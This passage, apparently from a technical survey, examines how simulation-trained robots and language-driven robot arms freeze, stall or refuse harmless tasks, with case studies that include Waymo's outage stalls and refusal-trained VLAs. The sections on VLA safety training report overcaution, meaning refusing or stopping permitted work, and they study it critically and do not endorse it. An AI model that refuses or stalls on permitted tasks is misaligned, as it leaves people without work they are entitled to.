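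The rewards help to explain why the learned policy kept moving. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal, and lost 1 point for a collision and 0.001 for each time step. With these rewards alone, trying to get through scores better on average than waiting whenever the risk of a collision is below 50%. Extra rewards for progress along the route made waiting even less attractive. The walking robot at the plank, whose penalty was ten times as large as its reward, stopped trying at a risk of about 9%.

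The simulated pedestrians also helped, because their software steered them around the robot on the assumption that it would do its share of the avoiding. Someone looking at a phone might not steer around the robot, so the policy could do worse among real people. The researchers note that a real robot could also have a safety stop triggered by its sensors. That might turn some of the collisions into timeouts, although a hard stop with a high threshold led to more collisions in the simulated crowds of Malmir and colleagues.

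Learned policies can freeze too. In *DenseCAvoid*, Sathyamoorthy, Liang and colleagues (2020) compared three policies in a test designed to provoke freezing, almost certainly in simulation. One used a depth camera, another added lidar (a laser distance sensor), and the third also received predictions of where pedestrians would be next. When the obstacle was 1 to 1.5 m away, the robot froze in 53%, 33% and 5% of cases respectively. The reported reduction in freezing of "up to 48%" is the difference in percentage points between the first and last figures, equivalent to a relative reduction of 91%.

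At less than 1 m, all three policies froze every time. The full system could drive forward at up to 1 m/s but could not reverse. This may have contributed to the freezing, since a robot that cannot reverse can only turn or stand still once it has come too close. The policy from Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues could back up at 0.2 m/s and sometimes did so to let people pass.

Other researchers have used reinforcement learning specifically to unfreeze a robot. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* describes a policy that accounts for coordination between the robot and people and helps the robot recover when it loses track of its position. The researchers report better results than earlier methods in both simulation and the real world.

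It is harder to establish how often a simulation-trained policy freezes among real people. In the 2026 study by Malmir and colleagues, the physical robot drove only among virtual pedestrians. Lin and colleagues recorded few timeouts in their mazes, but the obstacles there were fixed, so neither experiment can be used to estimate how often a robot would freeze in a busy corridor.

### Unfamiliar walls and phantom obstacles

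The physical Go1 quadruped from He and colleagues sometimes trembled near walls when it was trained without one particular kind of randomization. This happened because its training simulation had no walls, only cylindrical obstacles with a radius of 40 cm.

The policy receives distances in 11 directions, spread evenly over the 90 degrees in front of the robot. A cylinder 1 m ahead shortens only the three middle distances, while a wall at the same range shortens all 11, to between 1.0 and 1.4 m. Several cylinders could shorten more of the distances, but they would rarely produce the smooth pattern of a flat wall.

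The remedy was to add false distance readings in training. Whenever a reading extended more than 30 cm beyond the target, the simulator replaced it with a random shorter one that was still at least 30 cm beyond the target. The policy practised with surfaces of many different shapes behind the target, but the false readings never put an obstacle closer to the robot than the target. In this case, more randomization made the robot steadier. An observer could easily have mistaken the trembling for caution about collisions and reduced the collision penalty, which would not have given the policy any more practice with wall-like readings.

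Noise can also make a robot detect obstacles that do not exist. Real depth images are much noisier than simulated ones, and a patch of falsely short distances looks like an object. If the policy or its safety filter reacts to it, the robot may slow down or stop on a clear floor. He and colleagues tried to prevent such errors by blurring the training images, erasing parts of them and adding noise, and by filling holes in the real images.

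While setting up the dining hall, Trautman found that the first tracking system detected phantom pedestrians. It used a single overhead camera and looked for anything that differed from the background. It classified shadows, parts of walls and pizzas as people, and sometimes split one person into several. A planner would have tried to steer around them all. Trautman switched to stereo cameras, which also measure distance, so these errors show how phantom pedestrians can arise but not how often they stop a robot.

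Filtering out false detections delays the robot's reaction to real obstacles. Suppose a detector checks for obstacles ten times a second and wrongly reports one in 1% of frames. A robot that stops at every report would stop needlessly about once every ten seconds. If it waits for three reports in a row, and the errors are independent, a false stop happens about once every 28 hours. The robot then reacts to real obstacles 0.2 seconds later, in which time it travels 6 cm at 0.3 m/s or 60 cm at 3 m/s. The calculation doesn't hold for false reports caused by a shadow or a reflection, which may persist for many frames.

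### Motors that behave differently from the simulated ones

Most manipulation policies do not control the motors directly. They send target positions to a controller, which converts them into torques:

τ = K_p(θ_target − θ) − K_d θ̇

Here θ is the joint angle and θ̇ its speed. K_p sets how stiffly the joint follows the target, and K_d damps the motion. In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) varied these two gains and measured how well policies transferred from simulation to a physical Franka arm. Stiff, heavily damped settings gave the largest errors. The main problem was rapid joint oscillation, which persisted even in policies trained with domain randomization.

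The controller was stable when it received smooth commands and oscillated only when the policy was reacting to the arm's motion, probably because strong corrections amplified small errors in the simulation. The same gains had given the best match between simulated and real motors in tests without a policy, so an engineer who chose them for that match could have ended up with a shaking arm.

Oscillation can look like freezing because the robot moves back and forth without making progress. Running the controller with smooth, prerecorded commands helps to tell the two problems apart. If the shaking stops, the cause may be the interaction between the policy and the controller, which relaxing a safety constraint would not remove.

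In *Into My Arms*, the team responded differently to a mismatched controller, by slowing the robot down. Their humanoid care robot, AIREC, lifted a 15 kg medical mannequin from a bed into a wheelchair. In simulation, its joints followed the ideal formula above, but the real robot had a different controller whose exact equations the team did not know. The faster the joints moved, the more the simulated and real torques and positions diverged. The team therefore replayed the simulated motions at 10 Hz, a third of the training frequency, so a motion that took 10 seconds in simulation took 30 seconds on the robot.

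During the transfer, the policy was not running. The robot was replaying recorded motions without adjusting them to what its sensors measured. The researchers had chosen the slow pace, which an observer might have mistaken for gentleness the policy had learned. Even then, repeating the same motion sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

### Stops built into the machine

AIREC also has protective stops, one of which halts the robot if its zero-moment point leaves a square 12 cm on each side. The zero-moment point is the point on the floor where the forces that could tip the robot balance out. The team built this rule into the simulation, where leaving the square ended the episode and incurred a 1,000-point penalty, and gave the policy information about the robot's balance. They trained the policy to be cautious about this limit because crossing it on the real robot would trigger an emergency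 stop with a mannequin in the robot's arms.

The shutdowns for excessive torque or joint error were harder to deal with. The simulator only capped torque at the motor's limit and let the motion continue, but the real AIREC often shut down while lowering the mannequin into the wheelchair, a step that combined a heavy load with tight tolerances. The team could not overcome these shutdowns directly.

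Slowing down reduces only part of the torque a robot needs. At a third of the speed, the torque needed to accelerate a joint falls to a ninth, but the torque needed to hold up a weight stays the same. The researchers estimate that holding a 50 kg person half a metre away, plus the arm's own weight, would require about 375 Nm from each shoulder motor, which is rated for 220 Nm. Even with a bolder policy, the robot would need stronger motors or a different way of carrying the person.

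The simulated wheelchair could not move, so while placing the mannequin the policies learned to push against the chair hard enough to tip over a real one. The team deliberately added caution by enlarging the chair's collision shape in simulation, and the physical robot then avoided touching the chair. The extra clearance is a plausible safety margin, although the team does not report how often the chair would have tipped without it.

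Protective stops can interrupt human operators too. In a user study by Bronars and colleagues, 12 people remotely controlled a Franka arm to push a box to a target, in 1,297 trials. A trial counted as a failure if the arm exceeded a limit on position, speed or torque, or if the operator pushed the box out of the workspace. No learned policy was involved, so learned caution could not have caused a fault. If a study of learned policies counted limit faults and task errors together, readers could not tell from its failure rate how often the arm had stopped itself.

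### Robotaxis in a power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street. According to Fortune (2025), some stood at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking and did not cross. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, where drivers had to swerve around them.

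These cars are a useful comparison because they show what can happen when hundreds of vehicles share a cautious rule. However, their driving policies were not trained only in simulation. Waymo says it has more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving experience.

In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo, the cars' operator, attributes the delays to requests for human confirmation. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for a check before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused a spike in requests and then a backlog, and the slow responses added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and says they worked well in smaller outages.

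A backlog can grow quickly. In an invented example, staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 18 arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five cars a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last one will get its answer 15 minutes later. The waiting cars together block the street, even though each request might be sensible for a single car. Stalled robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so staff may have to free the cars in a particular order.

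Waymo's explanation may be incomplete because it does not mention that cars could have lost their connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. A disconnected car cannot receive an answer even if staff are free. More reviewers would shorten a backlog, but a disconnected car would still need a safe way to continue or pull over by itself.

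The checks may have prevented some collisions at dark intersections, but the stalled cars created new hazards for other drivers. Waymo's remedy was to send the cars information about power outages so that they could cross more decisively. This is similar to Lee's advice to measure a floor before randomizing it. The remedy does not show how the cars would behave in a different emergency. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

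### Finding the cause and estimating the frequency

It is rarely clear from a video why a robot stopped. An engineer can often find out by changing one thing at a time, as He and colleagues did when they trained the Go1 with and without false distance readings. In San Francisco, it would help a lot to record when each request left the car, when it reached a reviewer and when the answer came back. A long gap before the request reached the reviewer would suggest a network delay, and a long gap afterwards would suggest that the backlog was the cause.

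One well-documented case can show that a cause occurs on real machines, but not how common it is. Waymo's count of 7,000 successful crossings has no matching count of stalls, so the failure rate is unknown. It would be about 1% if cars had stalled at 70 other signals, and about 9% if they had stalled at 700.

Publicly reported cases are also a skewed sample. People are more likely to film a robotaxi that blocks an intersection than one that drives through it, and engineers have more reason to publish a fault once they have fixed it. Even careful experiments can lose cases. Trautman attempted around 800 runs to obtain the 488 in the dining-hall study, so an estimate of how often the robot stalled would depend on what happened in the other 300 or so.

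A few successful demonstrations are weak evidence that a robot does not freeze. After ten runs without a freeze, the true rate of freezing could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 3% takes about 100 runs without a freeze, and the runs need to include the crowds, walls and lighting found where the robot will work.

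## Language-driven robots trained to refuse or stop

A robot that takes instructions in words can be over-cautious by refusing harmless requests. For example, it might refuse to hand a baby a toy because it has learned not to hand over a knife. Several kinds of safety training for vision-language-action models (VLAs) could have this effect. In the largest test on a physical arm, average success on permitted tasks was about the same with refusal training (47.4%) as without it (46.0%). Most of the other evidence comes from simulation, and few studies count how often a physical robot refuses harmless requests.

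### Refusal training on a Franka arm

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs instructions that require nearly the same motion but differ in whether the result is dangerous. For example, the robot is allowed to put a power bank on a tray but not on a stove. A robot may fail at the forbidden task because it is clumsy rather than because it refused, but clumsiness is a less likely explanation if the same robot can put the power bank on the tray.

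The team fine-tuned two versions of each policy. The safe-only version learned from demonstrations of permitted tasks. The other version also learned from an equal number of refusals, in which the arm approaches the work area and then returns to its home position before the danger becomes imminent. Planning software generated the refusals, so nobody had to stage a hazard.

The team ran the hardware test with Pi 0, a VLA, on a Franka arm. Each of five task families had two permitted instructions and one forbidden one, and the team ran 100 trials per instruction in each training condition. A soft mannequin stood in for the baby, the power strip had no mains power and the cigarette was unlit.

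| Physical Franka arm | Permitted tasks completed: safe-only | Permitted: with refusals | Forbidden tasks completed: safe-only | Forbidden: with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand object to baby | 89% | 83% | 82% | 0% |
| Insert into outlet | 33% | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discard cigarette | 37% | 55% | 33% | 0% |
| Mix cleaners | 29% | 31% | 17% | 1% |
| Discard valuables | 42% | 35% | 41% | 0% |
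| Average | 46.0% | 47.4% | 39.6% | 0.4% |

If each permitted rate comes from 200 trials, as the protocol implies, the 95% margin of error on the average change is about 4 points. An average loss of more than 3 points is therefore unlikely, although this margin does not account for differences between training runs.

The average depends heavily on the cigarette tasks, where success rose by 18 points. Excluding those tasks, refusal training lowers the average by about 3 points. The drops on the baby and valuables tasks could each be due to chance. The extra demonstrations may have helped the arm with the cigarette tasks, or one training run may have gone better than the other.

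Stable success rates can also hide refusals. If the refusal-trained arm had refused one permitted request in ten and completed 53% of the rest, its average success rate would still be about 47.4%. Observers labeled trials in which the arm never engaged with the task, but the published hardware results include only success rates.

Chen and colleagues report the simulated results separately. On average across ten task pairs, Pi 0 completed 36% of permitted tasks with or without refusal training, while the training cut its completion of forbidden tasks from 33% to 4%. For a smaller model, VLA-Adapter, the completion rate rose from 25% to 26% on permitted tasks and fell from 22% to 1% on forbidden ones. The team excluded episodes that timed out or failed to start. If the timeouts included robots that stood still until the step limit, these rates would leave out some of the stalling.

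In simulation, refusal-trained policies still completed some forbidden tasks, such as handing something to a baby. Most of these tasks closely resembled permitted ones. The team concludes that the policies may have learned surface patterns instead of what makes an action dangerous. A policy that learned surface patterns could also refuse a permitted task because it looks like a forbidden one.

### Constrained training in simulated homes

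*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used constrained training instead of refusal examples. The simulated robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both, in homes with hazards such as narrow corners, fragile objects and knives balanced on table edges. The limit on safety violations was 20% of the number committed by a policy trained only for task success.

They compared the constrained policy with the task-only policy and with a policy whose reward included a fixed penalty for violations. Each entry gives the success rate and the average safety cost per episode.

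| Simulation | Task reward only | Fixed penalty | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

The fixed penalty lowered the robot's success on the longest task by 15.5 points, while the constrained policy raised it by 3.2 points and was also safer. Safety training therefore need not reduce success, but its effect depends on the method and perhaps on how strict the budget is. Zhang and colleagues note that halving the budget might slightly reduce success.

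They also tested the policies on almost impossible tasks. The constrained policy explored carefully for a while and then often stopped moving much. Its average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the task-only policy. Giving up like this on a task that was merely difficult would be freezing, but the higher success rates in the table suggest that this was not common in the ordinary tests.

There is much less evidence from hardware. The team ran a constrained policy for the pick-up task on a physical two-armed robot and reports that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation. The team provides only demonstration videos, without a success rate or a less cautious baseline, so the videos cannot show whether the constraint made the real robot hesitate.

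*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that this kind of constrained training often leaves some violations or makes robots too conservative. It proposes learning where the robot can still act safely and pursuing task reward only there. Across five benchmarks, this method's average success rate was 13 percentage points higher than *SafeVLA*'s, but excessive caution may not be the reason *SafeVLA* scored lower.

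### Stopping with an object in the gripper

Stopping a robot halfway through a task can cause accidents that refusing at the start would avoid. For example, a robot holding a bottle will drop it if it opens its gripper. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in simulation. They let an ordinary policy begin a forbidden task, then handed control to a policy trained not to do it.

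In one test where turning on a stove was forbidden, some of these policies reliably left it off when they had control from the start but turned it on in every episode they took over midway. Others did not finish a forbidden bottle-placing task but dropped the bottle. A test that counts only completed forbidden tasks would score the drop as a safe refusal.

To fix this, the team teaches the policy to hold still. For every moment in a demonstration of the forbidden task, the training target is zero arm motion and an unchanged gripper command. The policy also trains on demonstrations of permitted tasks. The team measured how often the policy completed the other tasks in the same benchmark suite from their normal starting positions. The forbidden-task rates below are for policies that took over partway through the task.

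| Training examples (simulation) | Forbidden task completed: Spatial / Object suite | Permitted tasks completed: Spatial / Object suite |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 100.0% / 100.0% | 99.2% / 94.2% |
| Permitted tasks only | 99.7% / 100.0% | 98.3% / 96.7% |
| Holding still only | 0.0% / 0.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Both | 3.4% / 0.3% | 96.9% / 93.1% |

A policy trained only on holding still was almost perfectly safe but useless. Adding permitted tasks to the training raised its success rate to 2.3 points below the original policy's in one suite and 1.1 points below in the other. The Spatial suite is a fairly demanding test of over-refusal because its tasks differ mainly in where objects are, so the permitted tasks resemble the forbidden one.

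Liu and colleagues also tested a refusal method, inspired by *HazardArena*, that returns the arm to its home position. Averaged over three suites, the arm still completed the forbidden task in 11.6% of takeovers and had a physical incident, such as a dropped object, in 4.1%. When the arm held still instead, these figures fell to 1.3% and zero.

However, holding still is not always safe. For example, if an arm freezes while tipping a kettle, the kettle keeps pouring. The team therefore tested a scripted hold first, and used only tasks in which it prevented both completion and physical incidents.

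### A filter that raised task success

A safety filter can also help a robot complete more tasks if collisions were causing its failures. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *VLSA* with AEGIS, a filter for vision-language-action models. A vision-language model identifies the obstacle most likely to get in the way, depth cameras locate it, and a control barrier function keeps the gripper away from it.

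Naming one obstacle helps avoid one kind of over-caution, because a filter that treated every object as an obstacle would also keep the gripper away from the object it is supposed to pick up.

The team tested the AEGIS filter with Pi 0.5 on 1,600 simulated episodes in which obstacles stood near the target or in the arm's path. When the arm could move and rotate its gripper, AEGIS raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. It also raised task success from 57.8% to 67.5% and shortened the average episode from 260.8 to 257.6 steps. When the arm could move its gripper but not rotate it, success rose from 50.9% to 68.1% and the average episode shortened from 278.2 to 262.3 steps. Without the filter, the arm often got stuck on obstacles or knocked them over so that they blocked the target.

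The shorter episodes do not mean that the arm moved faster. The average includes failed episodes, which probably ran until the time limit, so turning failures into successes shortens it. If every failed episode lasted the full 300 steps (550 in the Long suite), successful episodes took longer with the filter in all four suites:

| Simulation, with gripper rotation | Success: without / with AEGIS | Average steps, all episodes | Estimated steps per success |
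|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 59.3% / 68.5% | 199.5 / 194.9 | 131 / 147 |
| Goal | 60.0% / 82.8% | 199.7 / 166.3 | 133 / 139 |
| Object | 57.5% / 72.5% | 223.5 / 214.2 | 167 / 182 |
| Long | 54.3% / 46.3% | 420.5 / 455.1 | 312 / 345 |

The increase of 4% to 12% could come from detours around obstacles. It could also come from the filter letting the arm succeed in harder layouts, which take longer anyway.

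In the Long suite, the filter reduced the success rate by 8 points, even though it prevented many collisions. Hu and colleagues explain that a filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training, such as high above the table. The VLA may then behave erratically and fail to return to its task. From the success rate alone, the loss would look like over-caution, but relaxing the filter would bring back collisions. The team suggests training the VLA on more of these positions.

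They also compared Pi 0.5 with and without AEGIS on a physical Franka arm, using two tasks with two obstacle arrangements each. On video, the arm hits the obstacles without AEGIS and avoids them with it. They report no success rates or completion times for the physical arm, so the measured gain in success comes only from simulation.

### Warnings, judges and misplaced doubt

A written warning can make a VLA worse at permitted tasks without making it refuse selectively. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eight VLAs in simulation, including on instructions that were impossible or contradictory, such as a request to move an object that was not there. Adding a prompt telling the models to check for such problems first reduced success on valid tasks by 20.2 points for OpenVLA and 38.8 points for Pi 0-FAST. The prompt had less effect on how often these two models completed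 the original task after an invalid instruction, which fell by 5.4 and 20.8 points. The other six models showed smaller or opposite changes.

Many failures in that study also barely resembled refusals. When a model could do the valid task but failed after an invalid instruction, the arm still covered an average of 59% to 74% of its usual approach to the target. Someone who recorded only the outcome could mistake a failed attempt for a refusal.

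A separate model can instead judge each request and make the arm hold still if the request seems dangerous. In *HazardArena*'s simulated scenes, a judge given the image and the instruction wrongly stopped 10% of permitted tasks, averaged over seven kinds of hazard. The rate reached 33% for fire and 22% for personal injury. In a comparison of inputs, the same judge had a false-alarm rate of 14% with images and text, but 25% with text alone. The image evidently helps the judge tell a harmless request from a dangerous one with similar wording.

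*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) comes closer to a hardware measurement. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model, controlled a cheap SO-101 arm and attempted all 15 dangerous requests, such as putting chocolate on a cat's platter. Grover then showed the same model camera images from the start of the physical trials and asked whether it would carry out each request. It declined all 15 dangerous requests and none of 15 harmless ones, which used safe alternatives such as a banana. The check never ran while the arm was moving, and with only 15 harmless requests, the true false-refusal rate could be as high as 20%.

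*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger hardware study, in which six general-purpose models controlled a physical robot with two arms in 864 trials. All five tasks were harmful, so the study did not test whether the models refuse harmless requests, but their reasons for refusing suggest where over-refusal might occur. When the task was to stab a doll, 35 of the 69 refusals before any movement were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant, and the same doubt could stop a robot from tidying the doll away.

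When GPT-6 Astra directly controlled the physical robot's joints, it refused half of the requests to put a screwdriver into a toaster because it could not confirm that the toaster was unplugged and cool. No model controlling the simulated robot gave that reason. If the physical robot also refused to put bread in the toaster, a test in simulation might not reveal the problem.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that 72 models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average in text-based tests. Across all 72, models that obeyed fewer harmful instructions did not reliably refuse more harmless ones, but within the Claude and Gemini families they tended to. Those two trends are based on only seven models each, and the refusal rates don't measure how often a physical robot would stop.

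### How to measure over-refusal on an arm

A good test for over-caution includes permitted tasks that share part of what makes a forbidden task dangerous. Suppose an arm has learned not to hand a baby a knife. The test should also ask it to hand the baby a spoon, hand an adult the knife, and hand an adult the spoon. A policy that reacts to knives in general would fail to hand the adult the knife, while one that avoids babies would fail to hand the baby the spoon. If the arm also got worse at handing an adult the spoon, the training would have damaged its handovers in general.

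Tests should vary the scene as well as the wording of the instruction. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) includes a policy for a physical Franka arm that learned from 100 demonstrations to stop a knife operation near a protected target. Running the same operation with the target out of the way would show whether the arm stops because of the target or because it is holding a knife.

Researchers should count refusals directly, because a small change is easier to detect in refusal rates than in success rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 46% to 41%, they would need about 1,500 trials per policy. Detecting a rise in refusals from 1% to 6% takes only about 200, because rare events vary less by chance. Observers would have to distinguish refusals from missed grasps, preferably without knowing which training the policy had received.

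A useful first check is whether the arm touches a relevant object. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that VLAs without task-specific training were safe in 78% to 83% of simulated runs, but in half to four-fifths of those safe runs the robot never touched a task object. Training Pi 0.5 on safe demonstrations made it act more often. It touched an object in 84% of runs, up from 41%, and the violation rate in those runs fell from 54% to 21%.

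Peng and colleagues also compared simulation with a physical Franka arm in 12 matched settings, running each setting 30 times in simulation and 30 times on the arm. Success rates in simulation and on the arm were strongly correlated (r = 0.91), but violation rates were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.09). Simulation can therefore help rank policies by how much permitted work they complete, but measuring how much harm their refusals prevent requires trials on the arm.

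## How papers report the lost task success

Readers can spot over-caution only if a paper counts the trials in which the robot neither finished the task nor had an accident. Three of the ten hardware papers below let readers separate those trials from accidents, and none provides all four kinds of evidence. The entries refer to physical robots unless they mention simulation.

| Paper | Timeouts separate from accidents | Completion time or speed | Same task in simulation and on hardware | Less cautious baseline on the same robot |
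|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josifovski and colleagues (2022) | Only stops near a joint limit | Merged into a score | Yes, as a score | Yes |
| He and colleagues (2024) | Success and collision rates, so timeouts are the remainder | Yes | Different courses | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues (2024) | Yes | In simulation | Different courses | Yes |
| Zhong and colleagues (2025) | In simulation only | Yes, without obstacles | Different courses | In simulation only |
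| As and colleagues (2025) | Falls only | No | Yes, as return and safety cost | Yes |
| *SafeVLA* (2025) | No | No | Success in simulation only | No |
| *VLSA* (2025) | No | No | Success in simulation only | Yes, on video |
| Chen and colleagues, *HazardArena* (2026) | No | No | Related tasks | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues (2026) | No | Relative to the original policy | Yes | Yes |
| *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) | Yes, falls and two runs that ended standing | Yes | Indoors only | Fell at once, no counts |

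These papers all bear on caution and are not a random sample, so the table can't show how common each practice is in robotics.

A constraint's effect on task success can differ considerably between simulation and the real robot. Yu and colleagues report success rates in both for eight tasks with a robot hand. Their constraint keeps the policy close to actions learned from real data rather than limiting harm, and one baseline is reinforcement learning without the constraint. The constrained policy succeeded in 76% of simulated trials and 90% of real ones, while the unconstrained policy fell from 62% to 18%. The constrained policy's lead grew from 14 percentage points to 72. The exact size of the change is uncertain because several tasks had a narrower range of starting positions on the real robot.

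### Collisions per completed task

A robot that stands still scores well if only its accident rate is reported, as with the simulated ANYmal policy that never moved. Zhong and colleagues define a timeout in simulation as a run in which the robot stays safe throughout but doesn't reach the target.

He and colleagues plot the share of simulated episodes without a collision against the average speed of successful episodes. A timeout therefore counts as safe and doesn't affect the average speed. On the plot, the constrained policy with a halved speed bonus avoids collisions in 92.6% of episodes and averages 1.12 m/s. The accompanying table shows that it timed out in 43.5% of episodes.

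Dividing collisions by successes accounts for the tasks a policy fails to complete. With the halved bonus, the constrained policy collided in 7.4% of episodes, about half the 15.5% for the fast policy alone, but it also completed only 49.1% of episodes, compared with 83.2%. Its 0.15 collisions per success was therefore nearly the same as the fast policy's 0.19. The fast policy with a shield had 0.03 collisions per success.

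| Speed bonus (simulation) | Fast policy alone | Fast policy with shield | Constrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Normal | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Halved | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Of the constrained policy's three settings, the one with the lowest collision rate also has the most collisions per success. The differences between the settings are no larger than the variation between training runs, but they provide no evidence that slowing the policy down further made each completed trip safer.

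The ratio matters most when someone has to repeat every failed trip. If a thousand deliveries must arrive, and each new attempt faces a fresh layout, the policies with the halved bonus would need roughly this many attempts:

| To complete 1,000 trips | Attempts | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 1,202 | 186 | 16 |
| Fast policy with shield | 1,166 | 34 | 132 |
| Constrained policy | 2,037 | 151 | 886 |

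The constraint prevents about 35 collisions but causes 870 extra timeouts, or about 25 for each collision prevented. Collisions per success would not show these timeouts on its own, so a paper still needs to give the separate counts. The ratio is also undefined for a robot that never succeeds, though readers would not mistake that for a perfect score.

### Speed without the robots that never arrived

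Average speed over successful trials leaves out the robots that caution affected most. Peak speed can be even less informative. When He and colleagues halved the constrained policy's speed bonus, its timeout rate more than tripled, but its average peak speed in successful episodes stayed at 2.45 m/s. In simulated tests by Zhong and colleagues, a policy trained with a poor estimate of the robot's load and floor timed out seven times as often as the standard version, but its peak speed was only 2% lower.

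A time limit also sets a minimum speed for success. If the target is 7 m away and the limit is eight seconds, no successful robot can average less than 0.875 m/s. Making a robot slower can therefore raise its reported speed. Take an invented case with two trips:

| | First trip | Second trip | Average speed of successes | Average time, timeouts counted as 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.4 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 6.0 s |
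| After extra caution | 1.3 m/s | 0.8 m/s, timeout | 1.3 m/s | 6.7 s |

Both trips became slower, but the average speed of successful trips rose because the slower trip no longer finished and was left out. Counting the unfinished trip at the full time limit makes the average show the slowdown. Trips that end in a collision also need to be counted at the full time limit, because otherwise a robot that crashes after one second would seem to have finished quickly.

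Small numbers of successes may also weaken the evidence for the 36.8% saving in steps that Yu and colleagues report. The original policy succeeded in only one of nine ball-pouring trials and one of ten attempts to pick up a credit card. If the times come only from successful trials, as the wording suggests, the comparison on each of these tasks depends on a single run of the original policy.

Choosing which runs to report can have a similar effect. The bicycle's reported speed of 3.26 m/s comes from six runs, chosen from 79 attempts, that together cover the whole trail. The shortest of the six was 126 m, whereas the median run ended after about 74 m, excluding one bad day. The team discloses this selection. The six runs show how fast the bicycle can ride a given stretch, but not how often it gets that far.

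### What a score or a video can support

A single score can hide slowness by mixing it with other errors, as the distance-based score for the KUKA arm does. Suppose the arm starts 50 cm from its target and has 100 steps. If it moves steadily and reaches the target exactly in 40 steps, it gets the same score as if it stops after ten steps and stays about 8 cm away. The score therefore doesn't show whether the arm was slow, and possibly too cautious, or inaccurate.

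As et al. report the return and the safety cost separately, which is better than combining them. They write that their method transfers to the Unitree Go1 "without being overly conservative". A plot of the reward measured on the real robot supports this, as do 75 videos, in which they saw no noticeable loss of walking performance.

That is stronger evidence than video alone. But the task was to follow forward, sideways and turning commands, and readers can't tell from a single reward which of the three suffered, if any. Reporting the achieved speed as a percentage of the commanded speed for each direction would help. For the race car, the time taken to reach the target would show how much the extra caution slowed it down.

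A video can show that a robot is able to finish a task, but it is a poor way to estimate how often the robot stalls, because viewers don't know how many attempts the researchers left out. Even with recordings of every attempt, comparing two policies requires counting the outcomes under the same time limit.

### Curves that keep every run

A time-to-completion curve shows the percentage of all trials finished by each moment. Unfinished trials stay in the total, so if a policy completes 49% of its trips, its curve levels off at 49%. The shape also helps to distinguish slow robots from stuck ones. If the curve is still climbing when time runs out, a longer limit would probably produce more successes. If it flattened long before then, the remaining robots are probably stuck or have crashed, and separate accident counts would show which.

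The bicycle team used a related method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use to analyze patient survival. Here it estimates the fraction of runs in which the bicycle covers a distance d without falling:

S(d) = product of (1 − f_i/n_i) over all distances d_i ≤ d at which a run ended in a fall

At each such distance d_i, f_i is the number of falls and n_i is the number of runs still going just before that distance. All 79 runs contribute to the curves, including short ones that a highlight video would omit. The curves also show that the robot did much worse on April 24, when the median distance was 25 m on the lower part of the trail and 6 m on the upper part, down from 77 m and 25 m on April 8. Fresh leaves and flowers had changed the trail's appearance, and the robot's vision system marked more of the path as impassable.

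Two of the 79 runs ended with the bicycle balancing on the spot. These runs are marked with plus signs on the curves and are not counted as falls. They are not necessarily cases of freezing either, because the bicycle's operator can command it to stand.

A survival estimate can depend on how it treats a robot that stops moving. Suppose five bicycles set off, four fall after 40, 80, 120 and 200 m, and one stops at 60 m and stays upright. If the stopped run is counted only up to 60 m, the estimated survival at 80 m is (1 − 1/5)(1 − 1/3), or 53%. If that bicycle had fallen at 60 m, the estimate would be 40%. The first calculation assumes that a run which stops early would otherwise have faced the same risk as the others. A cautious policy that stops whenever the trail ahead looks dangerous breaks this assumption, so its survival curve would look too good.

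Measuring distance instead of time reduces the problem somewhat. A bicycle that stood still for an hour would get credit for surviving an hour on a time axis, but on a distance axis it gets no credit beyond the point where it stopped. To measure over-caution directly, a team could plot three curves against time, showing the percentages of runs that have finished, fallen and stopped for good. The remaining runs would be those still moving.

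*HazardArena* offers a way to tell a robot arm's refusal from a failed attempt. Chen and colleagues record an attempt when the gripper first comes within 10 cm of the relevant object, a commitment when the robot is about to complete the task, and a success when it does. An arm that refuses by holding still never makes an attempt. One that approaches and then turns back makes an attempt but no commitment, while a clumsy arm may commit and then drop the object.

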